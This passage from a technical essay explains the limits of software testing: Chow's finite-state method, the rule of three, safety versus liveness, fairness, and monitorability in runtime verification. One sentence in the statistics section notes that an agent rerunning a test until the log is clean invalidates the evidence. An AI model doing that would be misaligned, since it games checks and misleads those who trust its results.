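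Even when there are few enough inputs to test them all, a perfect score proves the function correct only under three conditions. The tester needs a trustworthy way to check all 4.3 billion answers, such as a slower function already proved correct. Each call must finish, so that the tester sees its whole execution. And the answer must depend only on the input. A function that counts its calls and gives wrong answers once the count passes 2³² would pass a test that tries each possible input once, then fail on the next call. A job queue doesn't meet the last condition, because what it does with a job also depends on the other jobs, earlier requests and the schedule.

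### Machines with a known number of states

If a program stores information about earlier inputs, testing each input once isn't enough. The tester has to consider sequences of inputs, and there are infinitely many. Chow (1978) showed in *Testing Software Design Modeled by Finite-State Machines* that finitely many sequences can still be enough if the tester knows a limit on how much the program can store.

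A *finite-state machine* has a finite number of states, and its current state and next input together determine its output and next state. For example, the lock on a single job in the queue has the states "free" and "held", the inputs "take" and "release", and the outputs "yes" and "no". If the lock is free, "take" returns "yes" and changes the state to held. If it is held, "release" returns "yes" and changes the state to free. In any other case, the lock returns "no" and its state doesn't change.

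Chow's method builds each test from two parts. The opening part brings the machine into some state and then takes one of the transitions out of it, and the set of tests must cover every transition in this way. The closing part identifies the state in which the machine has ended up. For the lock, a single "take" identifies the state, because a free lock answers yes and a held one answers no. Leaving out tests that are merely the beginning of another test, this gives three tests:

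| Inputs | Answers of the correct lock | Answers of a faulty lock |
|---|---|---|
| release, take | no, yes | no, yes |
| take, release, take | yes, yes, yes | yes, yes, yes |
| take, take, take | yes, no, no | yes, no, no |
| *Not among the three tests:* take, take, take, take | yes, no, no, no | yes, no, no, **yes** |

If a lock has at most two states, passing the three tests proves that it is correct. In the third test, the lock answers yes to the first "take" and no to the second, so it was in a different state each time. These are its only two states, so its answer to "take" shows which one it is in. It still answers no after a refused "take", so it has stayed held. It answers yes after an accepted "release", so it has become free, and yes after a refused "release", so it has stayed free. The tests therefore determine all four transitions, and with them the lock's answers to every sequence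 of inputs, however long.

The faulty lock in the table passes all three tests but can still break requirement S. It has a third state, which it enters after one refused "take". After a second refusal it becomes free, although a worker still holds the job, and the next worker to ask for the job gets it.

To catch it, the tester has to allow for three states. Suppose the known machine has n states, the unknown one has at most m, X is the set of inputs and W is the set of sequences that identify a state. Chow's closing parts are then

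W ∪ X·W ∪ X²·W ∪ … ∪ X^(m−n)·W,

where X²·W, for example, means any two inputs followed by a sequence from W. With m = 3, each test can contain one arbitrary input before the final "take". This gives six tests, and one of them consists of four takes in a row.

Chow's theorem guarantees that the tests reveal every error if its assumptions hold. One assumption is that no counter influences the order in which the machine does things, but the faulty queue's hidden counter does influence it. Another is that the correct version has at most m states. Chow was checking a design and could not look up this limit, so he wrote that "human judgment must be used" to estimate it. Later work, like the lock example, takes the specification as known and limits the number of states in the implementation instead, but the tester still has to guess the limit.

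The guess is likely to be wrong, and a cautious guess requires many more tests. For the lock, the number of tests is 3 × 2^(m−n), so every extra state doubles it. Vaandrager and Melse note that each additional yes-or-no variable in a program may double the number of states. A hidden 32-bit counter would give the lock up to 2³³ states, and the number of tests would then have more than two billion digits. Peleska (2008) notes that every computer system is in principle a finite-state machine, because hardware is finite, but the bound on the number of states is far too large for this kind of testing.

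Vaandrager and Melse propose the more realistic assumption that every state of the implementation lies within k inputs of a state the tester knows how to reach, instead of a limit on the number of states. The faulty lock meets this assumption with k = 1, because one "take" leads from the ordinary held state to the extra one. They call the set of machines that the tester considers possible the *fault domain*. The number of states that a machine meeting the assumption can have grows exponentially with k, so the new fault domain is much larger than the old one. They prove that two well-known methods of generating tests, Wp and HSI, already catch every fault in it, and give counterexamples for three others.

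A counter that triggers a fault only after N inputs is still outside the fault domain if N is larger than k. *Complete Test Suites for Effectful Automata* (2026) extends Chow's method to a wider class of machines, but its theorem also guarantees completeness only for a stated fault domain.

### Stating the assumption openly

The computer scientist Marie-Claude Gaudel called such assumptions *test hypotheses*. A test hypothesis is a statement about the program which, together with a finite number of passed tests, implies that the program is correct. Chow's limit on the number of states is an example. A *uniformity hypothesis* is the assumption that if a program handles one input of a certain class correctly, it handles them all correctly. A *regularity hypothesis* is the assumption that if a program is correct for all inputs up to a certain size, it is correct for larger ones too.

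The textbook chapter *Testing from Finite State Machines* uses a uniformity hypothesis to test Qui-Donc, a telephone directory service. The testers try one emergency number, 18 for the fire brigade, and assume that if the service handles it correctly, it will handle the others correctly. A footnote adds that for a safety-critical system they would instead test every emergency number.

For the job queue, a tester might assume that if no double take occurs with up to four workers and ten jobs, under any schedule, then none occurs with larger numbers. If the queue passes a complete set of these small tests, the hypothesis implies that it meets requirement S. But the queue with a special rule for 101 jobs passes the small tests and violates the hypothesis, so the tests can't justify the hypothesis. The tester has to support it another way, for example by checking that the code never uses the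 total number of jobs. Writing the hypothesis down lets someone else check it against the code too.

### Do many passes make correctness probable?

When we use statistics to work out what ten thousand passed tests show about a queue, the result is weaker than "the queue is probably correct." Most engineers would draw that conclusion anyway, since they would accept that tests can't give certainty but reply that they don't need it.

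Let p be the probability that a run picked at random from real use breaks requirement S. The probability that n independent runs all satisfy S is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1 in 1,000, the probability that 1,000 runs all satisfy S is 37%, so that result is weak evidence against a failure rate this high. For 3,000 runs, the probability is 5%.

After n clean runs, one can ask how large p could be without making this result surprising. If "surprising" means a probability below 5%, the limit is the value of p at which

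(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After n clean runs, one can say with 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most about 3/n. The 95% describes the method, in that if p is larger than 3/n, fewer than one series of n runs in twenty will be entirely clean.

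After ten thousand clean runs, the upper limit on p is therefore about 3 in 10,000. If the queue does a million runs a day, the results are compatible with 300 double takes every day. More testing lowers the limit but never brings it to zero, and requirement S allows no double takes.

The rule of three also doesn't give the probability that the queue is correct. For that, an engineer needs to start from some earlier estimate. Suppose she thinks it equally likely that the queue is correct and that it has a fault which shows up in a fraction p of runs. By Bayes' theorem, after n clean runs the probability that the queue is correct is

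1 / (1 + (1 − p)ⁿ).

If the fault she has in mind would show up in one run in a hundred, a thousand clean runs raise this probability from 50% to more than 99.99%. If it would show up in one run in a billion, they raise it by less than a ten-thousandth of a percentage point. So the engineer's reply is right about common faults, since many passes are strong evidence that the queue has none. But they are almost no evidence against rare faults, which are the ones likely to remain after ordinary debugging.

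High confidence in each part of a program also doesn't justify high confidence in the whole. Dijkstra observed that if each of N components is correct with probability p, the probability that the whole program is correct is something like p^N. For a thousand components that are each 99.9% likely to be correct, that is about 37%.

### One failure in a billion hours

Rare faults matter most where a single failure can kill people. Engineers who design flight-control systems often work to a limit of one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ hours of operation. If a system fails at a constant average rate of λ per hour, the probability that it runs for T hours without failure is e^(−λT). Setting this to 0.05 gives T ≈ 3/λ, which is the rule of three with hours in place of runs. To support the limit with 95% confidence, testers would need 3 × 10⁹ hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Testing ten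 thousand copies in parallel would take 34 years, and testers would have to start again if the software changed in that time. One copy running for a year without failure would support a limit of only about one failure in four months.

In 1993, Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA's Langley Research Center concluded that statistical methods cannot establish the reliability of life-critical software, because the amount of testing required is infeasible. They also examined two methods meant to reduce that amount. *Reliability growth models* extrapolate from the rate at which programmers have been finding and fixing faults, but Butler and Finelli showed that these models also require too much testing. The second method is to have separate teams write several versions of a program, which then vote on each answer. If the versions fail independently, they are very unlikely to fail together, but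 checking that independence at such low failure rates takes as much testing as measuring the failure rate directly.

Researchers have more recently studied a similar question for *fuzzing*, in which a tool runs a program on millions of automatically generated inputs and watches for crashes. Even after a long campaign without a crash, there is some *residual risk*, the probability that the next input would reveal an error. In 2021, Marcel Böhme, Danushka Liyanage and Valentin Wüstholz proposed the probability that the next input reaches new code as an upper limit on this risk, since a campaign reaches new code more often than it finds new errors. When a tool draws all its inputs in the same way, a classical method estimates this probability by dividing the number of parts of the code that exactly one input has reached by the total number of inputs. For example, if there are 50 such parts after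 ten million inputs, the estimate is 5 in a million.

Many modern fuzzers, however, keep inputs that reach new code and alter them to create more. This raises the chance of hitting a given error as the campaign goes on. Böhme and his colleagues found that the classical estimates therefore put the risk much too low, and they developed estimators that correct for this. The corrected estimates still apply only to the inputs that the fuzzer generates, and a fuzzer that detects only crashes will miss the error if two workers process the same job without crashing.

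The calculation with (1 − p)ⁿ is valid only if the runs are drawn independently from real use. Ten thousand runs of the queue on an idle laptop are weak evidence about a busy server, where workers collide more often, and repeating a deterministic test ten thousand times gives no more information than running it once. The calculation also requires that nobody chose the program because it passed these tests. If an agent edits the queue and reruns the same script until the log is clean, the final log will be clean whatever the value of p, so the rule of three no longer applies.

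## Why can no finite test refute a liveness property?

Suppose the 60-second script for the job queue ends while job 58 is still waiting. Requirement L is that every submitted job eventually finishes, so the script prints "fail". Call the recorded prefix α. When the log showed two workers holding job 37, the tester could argue from the prefix to a violation. With L, the same argument breaks down:

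1. The program has produced α, so α is the start of some execution σ in E, the set of the program's executions.
2. L is a liveness property, so α has a continuation β such that αβ satisfies L.
3. The tester has not seen the rest of σ. Nothing in α excludes the possibility that the rest is β, so it doesn't follow that σ violates L.

Users can submit only finitely many jobs in a finite time, so only finitely many are unfinished when α ends. Let β finish these one at a time and then repeat the last state forever, with no new submissions, so that every job in αβ finishes.

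This holds however long α is. If job 58 is still waiting after an hour, β can finish it in the 61st minute. If 40,000 jobs are waiting after a year, β needs 40,000 finishing steps, and the tester is no closer to a refutation than after the first minute. Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Saraç write in *Quantitative Safety and Liveness* that a finite prefix can falsify a property "always for safety, never for liveness".

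The argument also works for whole programs. Suppose a queue leaves some jobs unfinished forever, and we have a finite set of tests, none longer than N steps. We can build a second queue that copies the faulty one for N steps but keeps a hidden list of every job submitted. From step N + 1, it works through the list and serves new jobs correctly. This second queue satisfies L, but it produces the same logs as the faulty queue in every test, so any test that fails the faulty queue would also fail a correct one.

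### What a run can confirm

A tester can confirm smaller claims. If the log records that job 58 finished after 12 seconds, then "job 58 eventually finishes" is true of that run, whatever happens next. If all 100 jobs finish, the tester has confirmed 100 such claims.

The test has not confirmed L, even for that one run, because a user may submit job 101 after the script ends, and that job may never finish. It also has not confirmed that job 58 finishes in every run, since job 58 may never finish under another schedule. More runs would record more finished jobs, but no finite set of runs covers every job that users may submit under every schedule.

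A requirement that something happen infinitely often is harder still to test, because no finite run can confirm or refute it. If worker 3 must take a job infinitely often, then, as with starvation freedom, seeing it take a million jobs doesn't confirm the requirement, and a year without one doesn't refute it. Amjad and colleagues point out that no finite prefix confirms a formula of the form □◇a ("a is true infinitely often") or ◇□¬a ("from some point on, a is never true"). Yet every execution satisfies one or the other, so "□◇a or ◇□¬a" is true before anyone has observed any state.

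A run that halts is an exception. *Safety versus Liveness*, part of a tutorial on Lamport's specification language TLA+, explains that the final state of such a run repeats forever, so a condition holds infinitely often exactly when it holds in that state. But the tester has to know that the program has halted, and a program that has only paused may produce the same log.

Agents that learn by trial and error face a related limit. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) describes two environments in which an agent chooses between two actions. One action leads to the goal with a small probability p per attempt, and the other leads to a dead end with the same probability. Otherwise the agent stays where it is. The environments differ only in which action leads to the goal, and the agent can't find out until it leaves the starting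 state. Its chance of leaving within N attempts is at most 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is one in a million, a thousand attempts give a chance of about 0.1%, and for any N there is a p small enough to make the chance negligible.

No fixed number of attempts can therefore guarantee that the agent learns to "eventually reach the goal". In the same environments, no fixed number can guarantee that it learns to "never reach the dead end" either, although that is a safety property. A single visit to the dead end refutes that requirement for one run, but the agent needs to learn how to satisfy it in future runs.

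### Are liveness requirements meaningless?

Dijkstra (1987) concluded in *Position paper on "fairness"* that contracts should not include promises if nobody can detect when they are broken. He considered a loop that on each turn either prints 0 and continues or prints 1 and stops. The loop eventually prints 1 under a *fairness assumption*, which is the assumption that a program does not forever pass over a component or choice that is repeatedly available.

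Suppose a programming language promises fairness, and its implementer supplies a version that prints only zeros. The implementer knows he has broken the contract, but no number of experiments can prove it to his customer. Dijkstra called an obligation of this kind *void*. He contrasted it with a roulette manufacturer's obligation to supply unbiased wheels. A long series of spins can at least show that a wheel is very probably biased, but fairness is not a probabilistic notion, so statistics don't help. He concluded that fairness "can be ignored with impunity".

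Schneider and Lamport (1988), in *Another Position Paper on Fairness*, replied that the same argument would make termination a meaningless requirement, because nobody can show that a program never terminates by watching it for a finite time. Lamport also wrote a parody, *EWD 1013*, which reproduces Dijkstra's paper with "termination" in place of "fairness". He later added that the real argument for fairness, which the published reply had left out, is that it is useful for reasoning about concurrent systems.

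However, Lamport agreed with part of Dijkstra's case. In *Fairness and Hyperfairness*, Lamport (2000) says it is meaningless to ask whether a real system satisfies a liveness property, because answering would take infinite observation and real systems don't run for ever. People want a program to terminate within, say, 100 years. Proving that would require distracting assumptions about timing, so they prove the weaker statement that it eventually terminates. The proof shows that the program has no infinite loops, but it doesn't limit how long the program could take.

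Dijkstra's objection therefore holds for a customer who can only run the program. It is much weaker for someone who can read the code, because a proof can cover infinite executions that no experiment could complete.

### What a timeout tests

A test script has to stop, so programmers give it a timeout. This replaces "every job eventually finishes" with "every job finishes within 60 seconds", which is a safety property. Once a job has been open for more than 60 seconds, nothing later in the run can satisfy that property, so the script can justifiably report a failure.

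Henzinger (1992), in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, observed that a response within a time limit has many characteristics of safety, although an eventual response is a classic liveness property. He proposed defining safety and liveness relative to a condition, such as the progress of time. If the clock froze at 59 seconds, a job could wait forever without missing its deadline. But if the clock eventually passes every value, any queue that meets the deadline also satisfies L.

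A queue can fail the test and still satisfy L, for example if it finishes every job but needs 75 seconds for the largest ones. The failure correctly shows that the queue missed the deadline, but it doesn't show that the queue violates L. Raising the limit to 80 seconds would let this queue pass, but no limit works for every correct queue. Suppose a queue searches a list of all earlier jobs before it starts a new one, so that job number n takes n milliseconds. Every job finishes, but whatever the limit, some later job exceeds it.

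Suppose another queue stops forever after job 10,000. The script submits 100 jobs, they all finish within seconds, and the queue passes. The queue violates both L and the 60-second deadline, because job 10,001 will still be open after 60 seconds. The script never reached the bad prefix, which can happen when testing any safety property. Submitting 10,001 jobs would have exposed the fault, but a longer timeout would not have.

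*From Liveness to Promptness* says that designers who write "eventually" tend to mean "within k steps" for some k that they don't know. The paper adds an operator to temporal logic, "prompt-eventually", which requires such a bound to exist. The queue whose job n takes n milliseconds satisfies L but has no such bound. A test can't refute a prompt-eventually requirement either, since a job that has waited for a year shows only that any bound must be longer than a year.

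If a team knows its limit, for example because customers give up after a minute, it can write the limit into the requirement and test it with a timeout. If the team wants L itself, a timeout is a reason to investigate. When every earlier job took two seconds and job 58 has been open for an hour, job 58 is probably stuck, but that judgement is based on the queue's past behaviour, and the log alone doesn't prove it.

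### When the tester knows the program

The definition of liveness allows continuations that the program could never produce. A tester who has read the code can rule these out and may then be able to refute a liveness property with a finite test.

In an example from Lamport, a variable x starts at 1, and each step multiplies it by a whole number from 2 to 7. The requirement that x be odd infinitely often is a liveness property, because an endless run of odd values could follow any prefix. But if a run begins 1, 3, 6, x will stay even forever, because every multiple of an even number is even. Anyone who knows the multiplication rule can see after three states that the run violates the requirement.

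This refutation needs both the log and the code. Let R be the safety property "every step is one that the code allows". Some continuations of the prefix 1, 3, 6 satisfy R and others satisfy the liveness property, but none satisfy both, so it is a bad prefix for the intersection of the two properties. The same reasoning applies to job B if the log shows that its record is gone and the code contains no step that could restore it.

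Lamport calls R and a liveness property *machine closed* if every prefix that satisfies R has a continuation that satisfies both, so that a program that follows R can never reach such a dead end. A tester who knows the code of such a program still cannot show that an observed run will violate the liveness property, because the run can always continue in some permitted way that satisfies it. The program may still have other executions that violate it.

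### Runs that return to an earlier state

A repeated state can also prove that a program will run for ever without doing what it should. Suppose the program is deterministic, so each state fixes the next, and closed, so it receives no outside input. If state s₉ is identical to state s₄, then s₁₀ is identical to s₅, s₁₁ to s₆, and so on, and the program repeats the same five steps for ever. A job that was open before s₄ and stays open through s₉ will never finish.

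A finite path that returns to an earlier state is called a *lasso*, because it consists of a stretch leading up to a loop. *Liveness Checking as Safety Checking* (Biere, Artho and Schuppan, 2002) describes a counter that is required to eventually reach −1 but runs through 0, 1, 2, 3 and then returns to 0. The fifth state is the same as the first, so five states are enough to show that the counter never reaches −1.

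The tester needs the full state for this, and most logs record only part of it. Suppose job B is waiting, and worker 2 takes it, fails, and puts it back. The log shows job B waiting again. But the program may also be counting failed attempts, and may send a job to a more powerful machine after the third failure. In that case the full state hasn't repeated, even though the logged part has. If the state includes a clock reading, it never repeats while the clock advances. The tester then has to check that the clock doesn't affect what the program does next, and leave it out of the comparison.

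If a program has finitely many states, an execution that never does the required thing must eventually repeat a state. For such a program, as Biere and colleagues note, "eventually" is therefore equivalent to a deadline of as many steps as there are states. This rarely helps in practice. A program with just 64 bits of memory has 2⁶⁴ states, and at a billion steps per second, it would take about 585 years to reach the deadline.

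They propose a more efficient method, which adds a second copy of the program's variables. The enlarged program saves its state in this copy at some point, and a checking tool considers every possible point. The tool then looks for a run that returns to the saved state without the required event ever having happened. The absence of such runs is a safety property of the enlarged program, so tools built only for safety can check it.

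The method relies on the program having finitely many states. If a queue retries job B forever and counts the attempts without limit, job B never finishes, yet no state repeats. Cimatti, Griggio and colleagues, in *Infinite-state Liveness Checking with rlive*, point out that a program with infinitely many states can violate a liveness property without having a lasso that shows the violation, so the absence of lassos does not prove that the property holds. Cimatti, Griggio and Magnago, in *Proving the existence of fair paths in infinite-state systems*, mention software that fails to terminate as one such case.

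### Which loops count

When several workers compete for jobs, the next state depends on the schedule as well as the current state. A lasso then shows that the program can repeat the same choices forever, but the observed run might still leave the loop. If every schedule is possible, the lasso refutes the claim that the program has L, because the endless loop is one of the program's executions and all of them must satisfy L.

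However, teams usually make fairness assumptions, which exclude some of these executions. Biere and colleagues give the example of two tasks that each count from 0 to 7, with only one taking a turn at each step. The requirement is that both reach 7. If the first task takes every turn, it reaches 7 and stays there, while the second remains at 0. The state then repeats, which gives a lasso, but the loop is unfair because the second task never gets a turn. A fair loop would include turns by both tasks. Any turn by a task below 7 raises its count, and counts never go down, so a fair loop is possible only after both tasks have reached 7. The program therefore meets the requirement under the fairness assumption.

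Fairness has two standard strengths. *Weak fairness* for a step means that if the step stays possible from some point on, the program takes it infinitely often. *Strong fairness* means that if the step is possible infinitely often, the program takes it infinitely often, even if the step keeps becoming impossible in between.

The difference between weak and strong fairness determines whether a loop in the job queue is a counterexample to L. Suppose worker 2 takes job B, fails, puts it back, and repeats this forever, while worker 3 is idle and could finish the job. Worker 3 can take job B whenever the job is waiting, but not while worker 2 holds it, so the step "worker 3 takes job B" is possible infinitely often but never stays possible. Weak fairness for this step permits the loop, so the lasso refutes L. Strong fairness excludes the loop because it requires worker 3 to take the job eventually.

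A tester who dismisses a lasso as unfair therefore needs a reason to believe that the real scheduler is fair, and testing can't provide one. Lamport defines a fairness property for a program as one that is machine closed with the program's own rules, so every prefix that the program can produce has a fair continuation. This means a tester can never tell from a log that the scheduler has broken the fairness assumption, which is what Dijkstra meant by a void obligation. The reason has to come from elsewhere, such as scheduler code that offers each waiting job to the workers in strict rotation.

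An assumption that is too strong hides real faults. Assuming that a worker who tries a job infinitely often eventually succeeds is reasonable if the failures come from a network that drops occasional messages. But if the job needs a file that somebody has deleted, every retry fails and the customer waits forever, and the assumption wrongly excludes this case.

### What an unlimited search could settle

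Computability theory studies what programs can compute given unlimited time and memory. It shows that part of the difference between safety and liveness remains even for a searcher with the complete code.

Suppose an algorithm can recognise the bad prefixes of a safety property. A program has the property if, for every input, schedule and number n, its first n steps do not form a bad prefix. As with the job queue and requirement S, an unlimited search for a bad prefix would expose every faulty program but would never finish if the program were correct.

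Termination on every input has a more complicated form. For every input, there must be a number n such that the program stops within n steps. For simplicity, we consider deterministic programs that take a whole number as input.

| Claim about a program | Form of the claim | Can a search always confirm it when true? | Can a search always refute it when false? |
|---|---|---|---|
| It never produces a bad prefix | for all inputs and all n | No | Yes |
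| It stops on one given input | for some n | Yes | No |
| It stops on every input | for every input, for some n | No | No |

No search can refute every false claim that a program stops on every input. Given any program q and input w, we can build a program that ignores its own input and runs q on w. This new program stops on every input exactly when q stops on w. A search that could refute every such false claim would therefore detect whenever q runs for ever on w. We could then always find out whether q stops on w by running the search alongside q. Alan Turing's 1936 work implies that no program can do this for every q and w.

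A different argument shows that no search can confirm the claim whenever it is true. Suppose one could. We could then use it to list all the programs that stop on every input and return a number, as p₁, p₂, p₃, …. Let d be the program that, on input n, finds pₙ, runs it on n and adds 1 to the result. Since pₙ always stops, d stops on every input, so it must be in the list, say as p₁₇. But then d(17) = p₁₇(17) + 1 = d(17) + 1, which is impossible.

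A Π⁰₂ claim says that for every x there is a y that meets some condition on x and y, where a program can check the condition. Termination on every input is *Π⁰₂-complete*, which means that a program can translate any other Π⁰₂ claim into a question about whether some program stops on every input. These results apply to a single search that has to work for all programs. We can still prove that some particular programs terminate, such as a loop that subtracts 1 from its input until it reaches zero.

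## Which requirements can a single finite run settle?

Some requirements, such as "every order produces exactly one invoice", are neither safety nor liveness properties. For these, it helps to ask directly which verdicts a finite prefix allows.

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, introduced LTL₃ for this purpose. It is a three-valued form of linear-time temporal logic (LTL), the logic of "always", "eventually" and "until". In LTL₃, the log with the double take got the verdict "false" and a clean log got "?". The third verdict, "true", applies when every continuation of the prefix satisfies the formula. Only "?" can change as the run goes on. Amjad and colleagues point out that "?" is better understood as the absence of a truth value than as a third one. The run either satisfies the formula or violates it, but we can't yet tell which from the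 prefix.

We can't always work out the verdict on a compound formula from the verdicts on its parts. Before a run begins, "a is true infinitely often" and "from some point on, a is never true" both get "?", but joining them with "or" gives "true". "Worker 1 takes a job at some point" and "worker 2 takes a job at some point" also both get "?", but joining them with "or" gives "?" again.

### Good, bad and ugly prefixes

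A *good prefix* of a property is one after which the verdict is "true", and a *bad prefix* is one after which it is "false". A good prefix can still describe something unwelcome. Bauer (2010), in *Monitorability of ω-regular languages*, gives the example "the system eventually enters a bad state", whose good prefixes are exactly those in which the system has entered one. Negating a property swaps its good and bad prefixes.

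Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart call a prefix *ugly* if no finite extension is good or bad. A tester who sees an ugly prefix can stop watching, because the verdict will stay at "?". Some prefixes are not good, bad or ugly. If job 58 has been waiting for three states, "the job waits until a worker takes it" is undecided, but the next state may decide it.

### Guarantee, morbidity and finitary properties

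A property is a *guarantee property*, also called a co-safety property, if every run that satisfies it has a good prefix. "Job 58 eventually finishes" is an example. The complement of a guarantee property is a safety property, in this case "job 58 never finishes".

A *morbidity property* is the complement of a liveness property. Every finite prefix has a continuation that violates it, so it has no good prefixes and no finite observation can confirm it. Requirement S, that no two workers ever hold the same job at once, is a morbidity property because two workers could always take the same job next. Requirement L, that every submitted job eventually finishes, is one too, because a user could always submit a job that never finishes. L is also a liveness property, so it has no bad prefixes either, and every prefix is ugly for it.

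A property is *finitary* if observing a known, fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether it holds. An example is "a worker takes the first job within 100 steps". "Every job finishes within 60 seconds" is not finitary despite its deadline, because users may keep submitting jobs and any of them may be late. Yang, Littman and Carbin's theorem about what reinforcement learning can guarantee depends on the class of finitary properties.

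Every finitary property is both a safety property and a guarantee property. The converse holds if there are only finitely many possible states. Suppose a property is both, but no fixed number of steps always decides it. Then there are undecided prefixes of every length. Infinitely many of them share the same first state, infinitely many of those share the same second state, and so on. These shared states form an infinite execution whose prefixes are all undecided. But this execution satisfies or violates the property, so it must have a good prefix or a bad one, which is a contradiction.

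The argument fails when there are infinitely many states. Suppose the user first enters a number n, and a worker must take the first job within n steps. Every run gets a verdict after finitely many steps, but no single number of steps is enough for all n.

### If liveness meant guarantee

Amjad and colleagues note that guarantee could also be used to formalize Lamport's informal idea that something good must happen, as van Glabbeek has done. Alpern and Schneider's definition is still standard, and the choice of definition affects what one can say about testing.

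If liveness meant guarantee, termination would still count as liveness, but requirement L and starvation freedom would not, because no finite prefix confirms them. "The job waits until a worker takes it" would count, because a worker taking the job confirms it. But a tester can also refute this requirement by observing that the job's record vanished while the job was waiting. A finite test could then refute some liveness properties, whereas under the actual definition it can refute none.

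Nor would every property be the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Suppose L were the intersection of a safety property A and a guarantee property B. Every finite prefix has a continuation in L, and therefore in A, so A has no bad prefixes. A safety property without bad prefixes contains every execution, so L would equal B. But L has no good prefixes, so it can't be a guarantee property.

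### Three formulas on short runs

One way to find a verdict is *formula progression*, which rewrites the formula after each state into what the rest of the run must satisfy. For "p until q", there are three cases:

1. If q is true now, nothing remains to satisfy, and the verdict is "true".
2. If p is true and q is false, the rest of the run must again satisfy "p until q".
3. If both are false, no continuation can help, and the verdict is "false".

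When a job is submitted, the formula "every submitted job eventually finishes" becomes "this job eventually finishes, and every job submitted later eventually finishes". Once that job finishes, the formula returns to its original form. It never reduces to "true" or "false", however long the run continues.

Amjad and colleagues proved that progression gives the same verdicts as LTL₃, provided that the tool applying it detects every formula that is always true or always false. The formula "in the next state a is true, or in the next state a is false" is always true, so its verdict should be "true" from the start, but a tool with simple rewriting rules may not detect this until it has read one state.

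In a third kind of formula, some prefixes lead to a verdict and others make one impossible. *Towards Partial Monitoring* (Ferrando and Cardoso, 2021) describes a rover that inspects tanks of radioactive material in a simulated nuclear facility. The formula says that the radiation reading stays low until it becomes high or medium. If it becomes high, the rover must eventually move to a decontamination zone. If it becomes medium, the rover must inspect tanks infinitely often.

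| Formula | Events so far | Verdict | Can the verdict change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job 58 waits until a worker takes it | waiting, waiting | ? | Yes, to true or false |
| | waiting, waiting, taken | true | No |
| | waiting, waiting, record deleted | false | No |
| Every submitted job eventually finishes | job 58 submitted | ? | No |
| | job 58 submitted, job 58 finished | ? | No |
| The rover's formula | low, low | ? | Yes, to true or false |
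| | low, high | ? | Yes, to true |
| | low, high, move to decontamination | true | No |
| | low, medium | ? | No |
| | low, inspect tank 1 | false | No |

A *monitor* is a program that reads a run as it happens and reports a verdict. Developers often discard formulas like the rover's because the monitor may get stuck at "?". Ferrando and Cardoso keep such formulas and add a fourth verdict, "give up", for ugly prefixes. Their tool takes a monitor written as a finite-state machine and checks, for each state labelled "?", whether any path leads to "true" or "false". If none does, the tool changes the label to "give up". When the monitor reaches such a state, the rover can use the monitor's memory and computing power for something else. The monitor for "the rover inspects tank 1 infinitely often" can only report "give up".

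Another response is to allow provisional verdicts. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart proposed a four-valued logic, RV-LTL, which replaces "?" with "presumably true" or "presumably false" by treating the run as if it ended at the last observed state. For requirement L, the verdict would be "presumably false" while job 58 is open and "presumably true" once no job is open. A tester may find this more useful than a permanent "?", but the verdict can depend heavily on when observation stops. Amjad and colleagues give the example of a light that alternates between on and off and is required to be on infinitely often. The verdict is "presumably true" if the last observed state is on and "presumably false" if it is off, even though the light has worked correctly throughout.

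### Competing definitions of "monitorable"

Before building a monitor, a developer would like to know whether it could ever report anything. Researchers call a property *monitorable* if it could, but Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues (2019), in *An Operational Guide to Monitorability*, found no generally accepted definition of the term. Amjad and colleagues compare several:

- A property is *good monitorable* if it has at least one good prefix, and *bad monitorable* if it has at least one bad prefix. (They also count the property that no execution satisfies as good monitorable, and the property that every execution satisfies as bad monitorable.)
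- It is *weakly monitorable* if it has at least one prefix of either kind.
- It is *BLS monitorable*, after Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, if it has no ugly prefixes, so a verdict always remains possible.
- It is *strongly monitorable* if every execution has a good or a bad prefix, so a verdict always arrives.

The strongly monitorable properties are exactly those that are both safety and guarantee properties. All safety properties and all guarantee properties are BLS monitorable, and all BLS monitorable properties are weakly monitorable. These inclusions are all strict.

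A safety property has no ugly prefixes. If some continuation of any given prefix u violates the property, that continuation has a bad prefix at least as long as u, so u has a bad extension. If no continuation violates the property, u is already good. The same argument works for guarantee properties with "good" and "bad" exchanged.

Requirement S is therefore BLS monitorable, but it isn't strongly monitorable, because a run without a double take never gets a verdict. Aceto and colleagues give the example "Failure never occurs, and success eventually does", which is neither a safety nor a guarantee property. It is BLS monitorable because any prefix can be followed by a failure, which would refute it. The rover's formula is weakly monitorable but not BLS monitorable, because a medium reading makes the prefix ugly.

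Weak monitorability can amount to very little. Bauer gives a formula that says "a is true at first, and after that b is true infinitely often". A first state without a refutes it, and any other first state makes a verdict impossible. Weak monitorability can also disappear when a team combines requirements. Consider these two:

- b is true infinitely often, or a is true in the second state.
- b is true infinitely often, or a is false in the second state.

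Each property has a good prefix, but together they hold exactly when b is true infinitely often, which no prefix can confirm or refute. By contrast, Amjad and colleagues prove that combining finitely many BLS monitorable properties with "and", "or" and "not" always gives another BLS monitorable property.

Some of the disagreement arises because Amir Pnueli and Aleksandr Zaks defined monitorability relative to a prefix. A property is monitorable after a prefix if some finite extension of that prefix is good or bad. To call a property monitorable without naming a prefix, one must choose between "after some prefix", which gives weak monitorability, and "after every prefix", which gives BLS monitorability. According to Aceto and colleagues, "every" is the more standard reading, although "some" seems closer to what Pnueli and Zaks intended. The property "success comes before any failure, or recovery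 happens infinitely often" is monitorable only under the "some" reading, because a success at the start confirms it but a failure at the start leaves it undecided forever.

Published work on the subject has also contained errors. Bauer reports that one group wrongly equated the BLS monitorable properties with a smaller class and later corrected the mistake. Aceto and colleagues refute another of the group's claims. Amjad and colleagues checked all their definitions and proofs in Isabelle/HOL, using more than 2,900 lines of proof script. This check makes a mistaken inclusion very unlikely, but it doesn't determine which definition a developer should want.

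The ordering also assumes that executions are infinite. Alpern and Schneider make a terminating run infinite by repeating its last state forever, but Aceto and colleagues allow runs to end. A run can then end before its first step, so a monitor that always reaches a verdict must give one before the program does anything, and it can never change that verdict. In this setting, the only strongly monitorable requirements are those that all runs satisfy or that none do.

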